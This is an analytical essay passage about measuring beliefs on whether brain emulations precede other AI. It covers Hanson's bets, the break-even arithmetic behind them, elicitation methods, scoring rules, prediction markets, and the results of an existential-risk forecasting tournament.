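In *Idea Talkers Clump*, Hanson offered to take $1,000 if ems come first and pay $100 if other AI does. The bet breaks even if the probability that ems come first is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Hanson should want the bet if his credence is higher than that, and anyone whose credence is lower should want the other side. A reader who agreed with Metaculus' 3% would expect to gain 0.97 × $100 − 0.03 × $1,000 = $67 by betting against him.

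At least one reader accepted, calling the odds fair. Another asked whether the sums would rise with inflation, who would arbitrate, and how to classify neural networks loosely inspired by the visual cortex. Hanson was open to adjusting the payments for inflation and to larger bets, but he had no arbitrators to suggest. He thought the difference between an em and a brain-inspired design was clear enough without a formal definition. He used a broad test for ems, counting anything that began as a working simulation of a particular human brain, even after substantial modification.

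He was also willing to end the bet when either party died, or to commit their descendants to it. The choice matters because Eth puts most of his probability for emulation-first on long timelines, so ending the bet at death would exclude many of the futures in which Hanson would win. It would then be a called-off bet on whether ems come first *given* that human-level AI arrives within both lifetimes, and that conditional probability is likely lower than the overall probability that ems come first.

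A different commenter offered Hanson far better terms. He would pay Hanson $1,000 if ems came first, and Hanson would pay him $10 if they didn't, so Hanson would break even at a probability of 10/1,010, or about 1%. But the commenter would bet only if they agreed on what an em is. He imagined engineers copying a firefighter's brain, then removing pain, fear, the need for sleep and every interest except fighting fires, and he wanted Hanson to say that the result was obviously not an em. By Hanson's test it would be one, and the commenter complained that Hanson never answered him. Hanson was willing to bet at 9%, but no bet followed at 1%, apparently because they hadn't agreed on a definition.

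Hanson and Joshua Fox did bet at even odds. The bet settles when human-level or better machine intelligence routinely controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting brains at their equivalent in gate operations. If ems or their close derivatives then control more of that power than other AI does, Fox pays Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in S&P 500-like funds at the start of the bet. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox the same amount.

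For mixed cases, they added a spectrum that runs from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular brain to the general algorithms that typically appear in AI journals. The bettor whose end is closer to the outcome wins. The bet is void if its terms stop making sense, for instance because it's too hard to tell whether a machine's intelligence is general or which devices control which others. LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists the wager without an outcome.

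A bet at even odds breaks even at a probability of 50%, so this bet commits Hanson to a much higher probability than his 2016 offer does. His reason was the porting argument from the first section, extended to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes. He argued that such systems are rarely redesigned from scratch once they have adapted in detail to their surroundings.

Hanson's bet with Barnett turns on an official statistic, and is triggered if US labor force participation falls below 10%. Participation is still above 60%, so the bet remains open. This trigger is much easier to check than a count of gate operations, but it measures when people stop working, which could happen long after the first human-level AI, or never if governments protect jobs. The forecasters give Hanson a 3% chance of winning, but whether he bet sensibly also depends on his odds. A 3% chance is a bad bet at ten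 to one in his favor and a very good one at a hundred to one.

### The wager Hanson and Caplan never made

Hanson also tried to bet Caplan on how people would regard ems. A survey had asked people to compare the minds of thirteen characters, including a robot, a fetus and God. Hanson thought the robot scored badly only because people didn't credit it with pain, pleasure or personality, and that articulate, expressive ems would convince them otherwise. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that if the survey included such characters, people would see them as creatures to avoid hurting.

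Caplan declined at Econlib. He put little stock in a single academic paper on a weird topic, he didn't accept Hanson's reading of it, and he thought that survey answers would predict little about behavior. Most people who endorse vegetarianism, he pointed out, still eat meat. (A commenter replied that distrust of the paper was a reason to *take* the bet, since a careful new survey should then come out Caplan's way.)

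Caplan instead proposed bets that no country that now has more than 10 million people would grant any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States wouldn't extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay Caplan up front, and Caplan would owe Hanson if either legal change happened while both were alive.

Days later, Caplan looked at the survey's main chart, where the robot's score for experience was almost zero, lower than a dead body's. In Econlib (2017), he offered another bet, of up to $500 at even odds, that an em would score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a fetus scores about 0.5. Hanson didn't like that bet, and as of July 2017 they hadn't agreed on one.

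This is a pity, because anyone could run the survey now, without waiting for an em. Hanson's and Caplan's offers both break even at 50%, but they are about different propositions. Both men would be right if an em scored 0.55 and still persuaded most people that they shouldn't hurt it.

### Why a bet gives a bound

An accepted bet shows only that each side considers it worth taking. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against Marcus's $25,000, so the bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is 16.67%. If both simply wanted to gain on average, Remmelt thought a crash was more likely than that and Marcus thought it was less likely, but the odds don't show by how much.

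In the same way, Hanson's 2016 offer shows at most that his credence was above 9%. It could have been 10% or 60%, because a shrewd bettor asks for the best odds that somebody will accept, even if she would settle for worse.

Even the bound is approximate. Ramsey thought betting was a fundamentally sound but inexact way to measure belief, because extra money is worth less to people who have more of it and because some people especially like or dislike betting. He added that proposing a bet might itself change someone's opinion. Several such distortions affect the em wagers, and most are easy to quantify.

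**Risk aversion** matters when the stakes are a large part of someone's wealth. Suppose a reader is considering Hanson's offer, and every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. If she has $100,000, she should accept whenever her credence is below about 9.0%, which is almost the same threshold as the simple formula gives. If she has only $2,000, she could lose half of it, so she should accept only when her credence is below about 6.6%.

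The risk of default lowers the expected winnings and so raises the break-even probability. If Hanson thinks there is a 50% chance that a stranger will pay him the $1,000 decades from now, his break-even rises to 100/(100 + 500), or about 17%. Grilo (2025) describes a bet with superforecaster David Manheim that the unemployment rate in the United States would stay below 8% in 2027. Grilo stands to lose $2,000 or gain $1,000, and calculates a break-even of 2/3, explicitly neglecting the risk of non-payment. With a 10% risk that Manheim won't pay, it would be about 69%.

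Delay matters less if both payments fall due at the same time, because the loss and the gain both shrink in value. For a bet on ems, the payments would probably fall due at different times. Suppose Hanson would lose in 2030, when ordinary AI arrives, but could win only in 2060. If money earns 3% a year, $1,000 in 2060 is worth about $412 in 2030, and his break-even probability more than doubles, from 9% to 19.5%. Fox's share index mostly fixes this problem, because the stake grows while the bettors wait.

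**Vague terms** add the risk of losing a bet while being right. Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue falling below $8.5 billion. When a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* declared those criteria impossible to meet, another participant still considered a crash fairly likely. He expected investment to slump while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions, which wouldn't count as a crash under the bet's terms.

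**Signaling** can make a losing bet attractive. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), Caplan calls intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". (A commenter answered that a confident person may simply dislike risk, and a year later Caplan had three decent reasons for turning down Hanson's $10,000 bet.) Among people who talk like that, a public bet earns respect whether or not it wins. If the attention from making the 2016 offer was worth $50 to Hanson, his break-even probability falls from 9% to 4.5%.

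Some of these corrections raise the implied probability and others lower it, and nobody knows how large they are, so Hanson's offer is at best rough evidence that he believes the probability is at least 9%.

### When money is worth less if you win

A further problem is specific to bets about events that would transform the economy. The formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same whichever way the bet goes. Let m be the value of a dollar in the world where ems came first, relative to one in the world where they didn't. Then the break-even becomes

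p = L / (L + m × W).

If m is one half, Hanson's $1,000 is worth only $500 to him, and his break-even is 100/600, or about 17%. The same correction applies to the other wagers, and it raises small break-evens in nearly the same proportion as it lowers m:

| Wager | Equal value (m = 1) | Half as valuable if ems come first (m = 1/2) | Twice as valuable (m = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's 2016 offer, $1,000 against $100 | 9% | 17% | 5% |
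| The commenter's offer, $1,000 against $10 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Fox, equal stakes | 50% | 67% | 33% |

It isn't obvious whether m is above or below 1. In Hanson's scenario, humans who own shares or land get very rich and would gain little from another $1,000, while those who own nothing but their ability to work lose their income and would badly need it. Because m depends on the difference between the two worlds, it is close to 1 if ordinary AI would make people just as rich or just as redundant, however strange both worlds are.

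Fox's share index also affects the break-even probability. If shares are worth four times as much in the em world as in the alternative, but each dollar there is worth a quarter as much to the winner, the two effects cancel and the break-even probability returns to 50%.

People can bet against each other while agreeing about the probability. Suppose two people both think there is a 12% chance that ems come first. One lives on her salary and values money equally in both worlds, so her break-even probability is 9% and Hanson's side of the 2016 offer suits her. The other owns a lot of shares and expects to be rich if ems arrive, so m is one half for him. That raises his break-even probability to 17%, so he should take the opposite side. Both expect to benefit, so their bet isn't evidence that they disagree about brain emulation.

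### Paying the pessimist in advance

The extreme case is a bet on the end of the world, where m is zero for the person who bets on it and wins. Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which avoid the problem by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

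With no interest, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of doom, since he keeps $100 in one case and loses $100 in the other. Interest lowers this break-even point. If $100 could earn 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129 in 13 years. Yudkowsky would then break even when the chance of survival times $200 equals $129, which means a chance of doom of about 35%. At 5.5% a year above inflation, the $100 would double through interest alone, and the break-even chance of doom would be zero. Caplan therefore described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

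The length of a bet also changes what the same terms imply. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports giving Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 in 2030, again adjusted for inflation, so the money doubles in under four years. At 2% real interest, Colburn breaks even if the chance of doom is about 46%, compared with 35% for Yudkowsky. The LessWrong registry also includes a 2012 bet of $100 against $200 in 2112, adjusted for inflation. Almost any long-term investment would beat its return of 0.7% a year, so the bet is very weak evidence of what either party believes.

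Prepayment is only a partial remedy. The pessimist benefits only if he spends the money before the end instead of saving it for repayment, and if he can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, he should do that instead. Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively. The optimist has to trust someone who expects never to repay him. Under Yudkowsky's terms, his main heir is responsible for the debt only if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

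Paying early does not remove the other motives either. Yudkowsky required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a larger prepaid bet. The man expecting doom (presumably the same Greg, though the name is spelled differently) said he also wanted to show how serious he was.

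The method would work for ems in principle. A skeptic could give Hanson $100 today, and Hanson would pay back $110 if ordinary AI came first. Hanson would gain $100 or lose $10, which is ten to one again, so he would break even if the probability of ems coming first were 9%. Nobody would have to pay anything in the em world. But at 2.5% real interest, $100 grows to $110 in about four years, so over a longer wait the skeptic would do better to invest the money even if he were certain of winning. The problem is worse for smaller probabilities and longer waits. To avoid it, they would have to set the repayment at 110% of what $100 in shares had become.

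### A bet that Hanson lost

Hanson has already lost one of his wagers about AI. He bet that the GPT line of language models, the systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The Metaculus question on the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), opened in August 2020 and resolved "No".

The result wasn't close. *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B* quotes reports that OpenAI was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2023 and $2 billion a year by February 2024. If revenue rose steadily between those dates, the company took in about $750 million over those six months, and its total must have passed $1 billion by about April 2024, even without counting earlier sales. Fortune (2025) put its revenue at $10 billion in June 2025, counting consumer subscriptions, business products and sales to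 programmers. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, but Hanson had bet on revenue, not profit.

Losing the bet doesn't prove that he was unreasonable in 2020. At even odds he needed a credence above 50%, and a person who is right to be 60% confident still loses four times in ten. To judge somebody's probabilities, you need many of them and a way to score them.

The loss bears indirectly on emulation-first. Hanson's premise depends on ordinary AI developing slowly, and this bet was partly about how soon ordinary AI would be useful enough to pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2020 gave equal chances to a slow world, where ems have a 20% chance of coming first, and a fast one, where they have a 1% chance. Her overall credence in ems first was then 10.5%. If Hanson had a 20% chance of losing his bet in the slow world and a 90% chance in the fast one, his loss lowers her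 probability of the slow world to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%, and her credence in ems first to about 4.5%.

That is a big change from one bet, and it depends entirely on how closely she thinks revenue tracks progress toward human-level AI. A chatbot can earn billions while remaining far from general intelligence, and the revenue figures don't show how hard it is to scan a brain. If she thought Hanson was equally likely to lose in both worlds, she should have kept her estimate at 10.5%.

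Barnett, Hanson's opponent in the labor-participation bet, has lost a bet too. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought that dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two explained that his timelines had been too long, but that he also hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Extrapolating past trends would have shown him that he should expect to lose unless progress slowed down a lot. So the bet tested how well he understood its terms as well as his view of AI.

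## Asking people for probabilities, with and without a checkable answer

Hanson's 2016 offer was only rough evidence that his credence was at least 9%. Asking people for a number, as Metaculus does, is much easier. But many people have never had to decide whether something is 1% or 3% likely, so they may make up an answer on the spot. They also need a reason to think hard and answer honestly. Forecasters usually have one because they are scored once the outcome is known, but for emulation-first that may be decades away.

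### Getting a number out of somebody

Decision analysts sometimes use a probability wheel, a disk with an orange sector that the interviewer can widen or narrow. The interviewer asks a woman to choose between two bets with the same prize, one that ems will come first and one that a spinner will land on orange. He widens the sector if she prefers the bet on ems and narrows it if she prefers the spinner. When she has no preference, the orange share of the disk is her credence that ems will come first.

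She never has to name a number. Because the prize is the same either way, her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice, as it would in an ordinary bet. But the wheel doesn't correct for money being worth less in an em world. If she gives ems a 3% chance and a dollar would be worth half as much to her there, she'll be indifferent between the two bets when the sector covers about 1.5% of the disk.

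The wheel also works badly for small probabilities. A 3% sector spans about 11 degrees and a 1% sector under 4, and few people have strong feelings about the difference. An interviewer can instead offer her either 30 or 10 tickets in a lottery of 1,000 and ask which she would swap for the bet on ems.

Another approach is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this for rare events. A forecaster might name the number of deaths that she thinks a disaster's toll has only a 1% chance of falling below. For ems, she could name the year before which there is only a 1% chance that anyone will have built one.

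### Panels of experts

*Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), by the Delft mathematician Roger Cooke, describes a well-known method for combining experts' answers. The analyst mixes the questions he cares about with test questions whose answers he knows and the experts don't. For every quantity, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she should think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the truth. Over 20 test questions, then, the truth should fall below her low value about once, above her high value about once, and about nine times in each of the two gaps between. Experts who come close to this pattern and give narrow ranges get the most weight, and those who miss it badly get none.

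To apply Cooke's method to ems, an analyst could test neuroscientists on microscope speeds or the cost of tracing a neuron. But an expert on microscopes may know nothing about how fast ordinary AI will advance. Cooke's experts also give ranges for quantities, so the analyst would get one range of dates for ems and another for ordinary AI. To calculate the chance that ems come first, the analyst would still need to know how the two dates are correlated. For example, a long economic depression would probably delay both.

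The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which relies on discussion instead of test questions. Experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers, and the experts discuss their differences. Finally, they try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. Unlike Cooke's weighting, this process lets a neuroscientist learn from an AI researcher. But the most confident speaker can also pull the group toward a mistake, and SHELF has no test questions to show that this person's judgment is poor.

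According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of ways to put numbers on existential risk, conservation biologists have made important innovations in structured elicitation of this kind. Unlike people studying ems, they can check some of their estimates against animal counts.

### Scores that make honesty pay

The most common score for forecasts is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is t. Her expected score is

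t × (1 − p)² + (1 − t) × p²
= (p − t)² + t × (1 − t).

Her answer doesn't affect t × (1 − t), and the other term is zero only if she states p = t. So she does best by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some scores that look sensible are not proper. If she instead paid the gap between p and the outcome, without squaring it, her expected payment would be t + p × (1 − 2t). Whenever her credence t is below 50%, lowering p reduces her expected payment, so someone who gave ems a 3% chance would do best to say zero.

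The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is 0 and all others are negative. It differs from the Brier score mostly in how it treats extreme forecasts. If ems come first, someone who said 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 of someone who said 1%, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −4.6. Someone who said zero gets minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

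Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks for this reason. (Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so their figures are twice the ones here.) They reject a proposal to penalize forecasters more for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating it, on the grounds that underestimates could lead to deaths, because forecasters would then stop reporting what they believe. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, they argue, researchers should educate the policymakers instead of inflating the forecasts.

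### Telling 3% from 1%

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but the advantage can be tiny. If the true probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.02² = 0.0004 worse than one who says 3%. For comparison, always saying 50% scores 0.25.

It also takes a lot of evidence to tell which of the two is right. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favor of 3% by 3 (0.03/0.01), and each one that doesn't happen multiplies them by about 0.98 (0.97/0.99). If the truth is 3%, the logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

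0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per event. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.00, so it takes roughly 3.00/0.0132, or about 230, independent and comparable events to reach them. About seven of the 230 would happen, compared with the two or so that a 1% forecaster expects.

The same calculation works for other mistakes:

| Stated probability, when the truth is 3% | Extra Brier score | Extra logarithmic loss | Events before the evidence favors 3% by 20 to 1 |
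| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.073 | about 41 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.013 | about 230 |
| 10% | 0.0049 | 0.037 | about 82 |

If the true probability is 3%, saying 10% is about six times as bad as saying 0.1% by the Brier score, but only half as bad by the logarithmic score. The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points, and an answer can't be more than three points too low. A forecaster who cares about her Brier score and isn't sure of her number therefore risks little by giving a very low answer.

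Whether emulation comes before ordinary AI will be settled only once. If ordinary AI arrives first, that favors a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 3% by a factor of only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. If emulations arrive first, that favors the forecaster who said 3% by 3 to 1, which is still far from conclusive.

We can still check whether a forecaster is reliable in general by collecting all the events she gave a 3% chance and counting how many happened. If about 3% did, she is well calibrated at that level. But most of those events will be things like elections and product launches, which resolve within a year or two. The result applies to her forecasts about ems only if she is as good at forecasting the 2060s as the next year or two.

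### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Hanson, one of the method's pioneers, designed an automated market that uses the logarithmic score. Each trader earns the improvement in score she makes over the previous price, multiplied by a constant that the sponsor chooses.

From that, we can calculate how much a market would pay a trader for being right about ems. Suppose the constant is $100 and the price is at 1%. A trader who moves it to 3% gains $110 if ems come first and loses $2.04 if they don't. If her 3% is correct, she makes $1.32 on average, and to earn it she has to read up on neuroscience and AI and then wait decades.

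Ordinary markets, by contrast, can overprice unlikely outcomes that are decades away. If the contract trades at 3 cents, someone who is certain that ems *won't* come first can take the other side for 97 cents and collect $1. But if the contract settles in 2050, she earns about 0.13% a year, less than she'd get from a savings account. The price can therefore stay at 3 cents for years even if every trader thinks it's too high. The betting markets Hanson favors would need a large subsidy to produce a reliable probability for a premise as unlikely and distant as his.

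Karger and colleagues prefer polls to markets. In these polls, forecasters state probabilities and researchers combine them statistically. They cite a study by Pavel Atanasov and others (2017) in which polls tended to beat markets on questions lasting months or years. Markets have the advantage of giving traders continuous feedback through price changes, but polls are better for identifying good forecasters.

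### When the answer will come too late

If forecasters won't learn the outcome in time, researchers can score them against something else. Three methods have attracted the most interest.

Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in *Science* in 2004. Everyone answers a question and predicts how others will answer. People earn points for predicting the split accurately and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than predicted. Suppose researchers are asked whether emulation-first has more than a 1% chance, and 30% say yes while the geometric mean of the predictions was 20%. Everyone who said yes gets ln(30/20), or about 0.41, for their answer, and everyone who said no gets ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

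This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who thinks the chance is above 1% will expect that opinion to be more common than doubters realize, so she expects it to earn the bonus. The argument holds only if the group is large and its members start from similar assumptions.

Prelec and others later used the same idea to find correct answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know better expect most others to get it wrong, so "no", the right answer, is more popular than people predicted. The method works there because some people know the answer, but nobody knows whether ems will come first. If many researchers had read the same misleading article about brain scanning, and each underestimated how many others had read it, the article's conclusion would be surprisingly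 common and everyone who repeated it would earn the bonus.

Ezra Karger and others introduced **reciprocal scoring** in 2021. Organizers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The teams can be scored within days, even on a question about 2060. If both teams take the exercise seriously, each can best predict the other's median by studying the question carefully itself. Karger and colleagues report that on questions with known answers, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as forecasts of the events themselves.

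The organizers have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing, because two teams that both say 50% to everything would score perfectly. Shared mistakes are harder to prevent. Suppose nearly everyone on both teams gives ems a 1% chance, and one forecaster discovers good evidence for 5%. If the others are unlikely to find it, she will score best by still answering 1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and consider this most serious when teams judge policies that no one will carry out exactly as described, because no later event can correct their answers.

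**Nearer questions.** Researchers can also look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the distant one, and score forecasts of those. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a validated emulation of a mouse brain by 2040. She'd give emulation-first a 15% chance if that happened and about 1.7% if it didn't. Averaging over both cases gives her current 3%:

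0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 1.7% ≈ 3%.

To choose between candidate questions, Karger and colleagues compute an "Evidence Ratio", which is the difference between the forecasters' average answers in the two cases divided by the average spread of their answers within each case. If the answers for the mouse vary by 8 percentage points in one case and 2 in the other, the average spread is 5 and the ratio is 13.3/5, or about 2.7. For a question about whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the ratio would be close to zero.

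Useful questions are scarce because the most informative events are usually very unlikely. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would make human extinction seem far more likely but is itself extremely unlikely. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, but they would barely change estimates of extinction risk.

A forecaster who predicts the mouse correctly earns a good score whether or not mice have anything to do with the race between ems and ordinary AI. Only the panel's opinion links the two. The Evidence Ratio can make this problem worse because it rises when forecasters agree, and forecasters who all share one wrong theory will agree closely.

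### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of several of these ideas ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They answered questions on topics ranging from AI benchmarks to human extinction. The study had four stages, and the two groups worked separately at first and later debated each other.

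You can't pay somebody for correctly predicting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the tournament's prize money was therefore for things like persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters that might lead to extinction, and reciprocal scoring.

The two groups' final forecasts differed widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed least on nuclear war and most on AI. In the institute's full report, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

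Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones.

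Some participants had more mundane explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads. If their experiences were typical, we can learn less from the tournament about whether experts and superforecasters can persuade each other than about whether they do so in writing when they are tired.

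The experts weren't a random sample, either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about existential risk is common in that movement. A commenter added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with only 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world also tend to find it plausible.

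The people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. By the logic of reciprocal scoring, that is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But predicting the crowd's answers is easier for someone whose own opinion is near the middle. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This could explain the result without implying that they were wrong about AI.

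### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The table also includes one claim that is still open, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

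| Claim | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
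| Bostrom affirms general AI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | Open |

Those four outcomes clearly aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was going to miss on all four. If they were independent, they would favor the domain experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios, but the evidence could be closer to that of a single surprise, which would favor them by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

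The experts' advantage disappeared on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tons and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

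Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Always forecasting 0% is hard to beat on such questions, because if the true chance is 3%, the expected Brier score is only 0.0009 worse than it would be for a forecast of 3%.

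The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-run risks. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-range views to trust, as researchers had hoped it would. With 38 questions, many of them related, the study could easily have missed a modest link, but its data don't justify dismissing either side because of its track record.

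The mistakes about AI matter for estimates of emulation-first. Hadshar, who summarized the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system as 2060 and the experts' as 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old video game. If AI took until 2060, ems would have a fair amount of time to arrive first. If the people who give emulation-first 1% to 3% also expect AI too late, their estimates are too high.

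The Bostrom question won't settle much in 2030. If he affirms that general AI exists, that favors the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it favors the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

### Looking for a question that would settle it

In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and had them look for shorter-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that participants spent 25 to 100 hours each and that both groups could summarize the other's arguments well.

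One of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030, or about 1.2 points for the median pair of participants, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. Little of their disagreement is about the next few years, so forecasts of that period can't do much to resolve it. Disagreement about emulation-first might be a little easier to resolve this way, because emulations of a fly, a mouse and a human would be natural milestones, and rapid progress in ordinary AI would be direct evidence against it.

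The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected forecasts that will be easier to check. Its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. This time the groups nearly agreed. Economists gave a 61% chance to either moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, AI experts 62%, forecasters 55% and the public 59%.

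Four very different groups arrived at this number, perhaps partly because of the way the survey described the possibilities. Somebody with no opinion who split her probability evenly among slow, moderate and rapid progress would have given moderate and rapid progress a combined 67%. Nobody can check the number before 2030.

Many of the survey's forecasts may never be scored. Economists also predicted what would happen if progress were rapid, which they gave only a 14% chance. If progress isn't rapid, those forecasts can't be scored, just as a conditional bet is called off when its condition isn't met. With rapid progress, they expected 55% of American adults to be in the labor force in 2050, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 45.5% and 61%. Hanson's bet with Barnett requires the figure to fall below 10%, so if the economists are right, the bet won't be settled for a long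 time.

### One risk, two answers

The way researchers ask for a probability can change the answer, and for small probabilities the change can be enormous. This complicates our assumption so far that each person has a credence and that the problem is to elicit and check it.

The institute's full tournament report describes a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance" and showed them examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

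Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

The format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from each. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may well choose a number close to the ones in those examples. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers proposed experiments to separate the two, such as showing the same rare events as percentages, or asking for 1 in X after examples like the roll of a die. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it would be smaller for experts, most of whom already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a factor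 of several hundred.

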